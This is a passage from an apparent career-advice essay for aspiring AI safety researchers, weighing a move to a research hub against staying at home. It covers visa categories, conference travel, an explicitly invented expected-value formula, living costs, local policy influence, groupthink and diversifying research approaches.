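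Doctoral students can often arrange a visit themselves. Visits work best when the student's supervisor writes papers with somebody at the host university, or when the student has corresponded with a researcher there about a specific experiment. Stony Brook University's *J-1 Short-Term Scholar* lists these requirements for a J-1 visit of up to six months: a defined purpose, sponsorship by a department, at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, adequate English, funding and health insurance. In the UK, citizens of many countries also need security clearance, which can take weeks, before doing research in subjects such as computer science.

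The choice between two J-1 categories matters a lot to anyone who may want to return. A short-term scholar can stay for at most six months, but does not trigger the waiting periods for repeat visits. San José State University's *J-1 EV Definitions* explains that someone who comes as a research scholar, even for three months, normally has to wait 24 months after finishing before starting another research scholar programme. The short-term category is therefore better for a student planning a three-month visit, because it leaves a longer stay possible the following year. The State Department's *research scholar* adds that candidates for tenure-track posts cannot use the research scholar category.

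Long exchange visits have become slightly more secure. In November 2026, a Massachusetts court struck down a rule that would have made foreign students and exchange visitors apply for an extension after at most four years. National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* (2026) notes that the older system, which lets them stay until their programme ends, remains in force.

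Getting through the consulate may be the slowest part. Masuda, Funai, Eifert & Mitchell's *Business Immigration Monthly* (December 2026) said appointments were limited and told employers to expect longer interviews, with more attention to applicants' social media posts, money and reasons for travelling. The United States also suspends some kinds of visa for citizens of particular countries and changes the list at short notice, so a researcher should check the list before applying for a programme there.

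Conferences abroad are easier to attend for people with strong passports. Taiwanese citizens, for example, can usually visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa, so the engineer could attend a conference in San Francisco and spend the following week meeting researchers in Berkeley. The Southeast Asian researcher could not count on getting a visitor visa. A conference in Singapore was a better option for him, and many American and British researchers would be there too.

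A conference trip might cost $2,500, more than the computing allowance in the earlier six-month budget. The trip is easier to justify for someone with a paper or poster, which gives strangers a reason to start a conversation. A researcher can get more from it by writing to eight or ten people a month ahead, asking each for half an hour and sending a page about the project. A beginner with no results would probably gain more by spending the money on experiments.

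The Fulbright scholars Kahn and MacGarvie studied kept up their American contacts, but they had formed those contacts over years of doctoral study. Someone who visits for three months forms far weaker ties.

Unfinished joint work is probably the best way to make a contact last. Before leaving, a visitor can agree with collaborators on one more experiment, who will write each part of the paper, and a call every two weeks. A visitor who leaves with only a list of names will find most of them hard to reach within a few months. Programmes could easily measure whether these contacts last by counting how many fellows publish with their mentors one and three years later.

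### Comparing the plans with numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see which assumptions matter:

*V* = *v* × *p* × *q* × (*T* − *t*)

*V* is the expected amount of safety research, measured in years of a hub researcher's output. *v* is the chance of getting permission to move, and *p* is the chance of then getting a research post. *q* is yearly output relative to a hub researcher's. *T* is the number of years in which research will matter, and *t* is the number of years before the person starts. For someone who stays at home, *v* is 1.

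**All the inputs below are invented.** They describe someone who could move to a hub immediately and would otherwise work in an adjacent group for four years before shifting to safety at home. Research matters for ten years in this example.

| Plan | *v* | *p* | *q* | *T* | *t* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move now | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Adjacent work, then a shift at home | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 2.16 |

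Moving is better here only if the chance of getting permission is above 80% (2.16 ÷ 2.7 = 0.8). A US citizen in Ohio and an Irish citizen considering London are both above that threshold. A Filipino who depends on the H-1B lottery is probably well below it.

With permission certain, staying overtakes moving only if *T* is more than 19 years, because 0.3(*T* − 1) and 0.36(*T* − 4) are equal at that point. Most forecasts of very capable AI leave less time than that. Other changes have larger effects:

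| One change from the example | Move now | Stay and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Research matters for only 5 years | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| The chance of permission is 50% | 1.35 | 2.16 |
| The shift comes after 2 years | 2.7 | 2.88 |
| Output at home is 90% of a hub researcher's | 2.7 | 3.24 |

The third row is the most useful for people who cannot move, because they can't do much about visa rules but can often start safety work sooner. In this example, staying does as well as moving if the shift to safety work comes after two and a half years, so a side project in the second year of a doctorate could make up for the whole disadvantage of staying. The value of *q* depends on the work and, as the Fulbright studies suggest, on the country's income. It may well be above 0.6 for someone with good colleagues nearby.

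The formula leaves out several things that could reverse the result.

The estimate of 2.7 for moving counts a failed move as worth nothing. But someone who spends a year looking in a hub without success can go home and take the adjacent route, starting safety research in year five. That is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.8. Since the search fails 70% of the time, including this fallback raises the value of moving to 3.96. The year in San Francisco is still expensive, so it is better to apply from home first and resign only after getting an offer.

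**The chance to move later.** Suppose the researcher who stayed has a 70% chance of getting a visa after four years and, thanks to a better record, a 60% chance of then getting a post in the hub. The remaining six years are worth 0.6 × 1 × 6 = 3.6 with the visa, or 2.16 at home without it. The expected value is 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 2.16 ≈ 3.17, nearly 50% more than planning to stay for good.

**The value of adjacent work.** The example assumes that the four years before the shift have no value. If each were worth 0.135 of a year of safety research, the two plans would be equal. A student in adversarial robustness might easily exceed that, while one who makes advertising models more efficient might do harm.

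**What others would have done.** If the runner-up would do the hub job 80% as well, hiring the researcher adds only 20% of 2.7, or 0.54. But there may be nobody else to study jailbreaks in Tagalog, in which case the researcher adds the full value of that study.

**Family and savings** do not fit into the formula. A partner who would have to give up a career, or a parent who needs care, can make a move wrong at any value of *V*. Savings limit how many times a person can try, so someone who can afford only one failed move should wait for better chances than someone who can afford three.

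The results depend too much on guesses to settle a close decision. If a plan is better when *q* is 0.6 but worse when it is 0.75, the researcher should get a better estimate of *q*, for instance by doing a remote project for three months and seeing how much gets done.

### What staying offers

**Lower living costs** let people take more time. Savings of $18,000 last ten months in a city where a researcher needs $1,800 a month, but four months where they need $4,500. This matters most before a first research job, when several rejections in a row are normal. One American who was short of money wanted to move to the Bay Area to work on AI risk. A more experienced person warned that constant worry about money makes learning harder, and that research becomes very difficult for someone whose life is unstable.

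Hub salaries are higher as well, so an employee may save more in San Francisco than at home. The cost argument therefore applies mainly to people who have no job offer yet. The American's other reason for moving was to find a community instead of sitting alone in the house all day. Someone who depends on other people for motivation can lose more by working alone than they save by living somewhere cheaper, though a desk near other researchers in a closer city might solve the problem.

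**Local influence** is hard to take abroad. Writing from Latin America, lamparita (2026) asked in *Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* whether people there had to migrate to make a difference, given that many important policy jobs require US citizenship. Citizenship can also be a reason to stay, since a Brazilian can vote in Brazil and can advise its ministries more easily than a better-known American expert can. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so an engineer there who understood both chips and AI policy could have influence that very few people in Berkeley have.

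However, the most advanced AI companies are governed mainly by American law, so many governments have little influence over them. The American received similar advice about local politics but could not see how to make a paid career of it. Influence at home is a strong reason to stay for someone with policy skills in a country that matters to the AI supply chain or to international agreements, but a weak one for someone who wants to study the internals of neural networks.

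**Less groupthink** benefits the field as well as the researcher. The forum post that proposed offices in more cities argued that too much concentration discourages new ideas. It pointed out that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and that their disagreements improve the work of both. The Southeast Asian researcher half-joked that missing the lunchtime conversations would also spare him the information cascades, in which people follow those who chose before them and ignore their own evidence. For example, if three respected researchers switch to a new method, a fourth may switch because they did.

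Distance alone does not make people think independently. A student in Nairobi who reads the same forums, takes the same online course and applies to the same funders as a student in Berkeley may adopt the same opinions a few months later. People who don't hear the doubts that circulate inside a hub may even trust a popular idea more than its inventors do, a risk the Southeast Asian researcher also saw. Colleagues in an adjacent field, such as computer security or statistics, offer better protection than distance because they know other methods and have no reason to defend the current fashion in alignment. A researcher can present each new safety proposal to them and write down their objections before reading what alignment researchers think of it.

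**Varied career plans** make it less likely that everyone fails for the same reason. The person who advised the American thought that too many people were moving to the Bay Area, specialising in machine learning, joining an AI company or safety start-up, and relying on Claude to speed up their work. If one part of that plan turns out to be a mistake, they all suffer together. Many people outside the hubs suffered this way when FTX collapsed, because their projects depended on the same donor.

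Suppose, using invented numbers, that five research approaches each have an independent 10% chance of solving an important problem. If 100 researchers all choose the same approach, the chance of success is 10%. If 20 work on each, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. This assumes that 20 people are enough to give an approach that 10% chance. If every approach needs 60 people, spreading out gives no chance of success, and it is better for the researchers to work on the same one.

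The field also gets most of the benefit, while the person who takes the unusual path carries the risk. Employers may find their record hard to judge, and fewer people can review their work. A beginner should therefore not choose a neglected topic only because it is neglected. A researcher in Munich who already knows formal verification, and can explain to two alignment researchers why it might help, has a good reason to work on it. Someone who would have to learn it from scratch is probably better off with a popular topic and a good supervisor for the first project.
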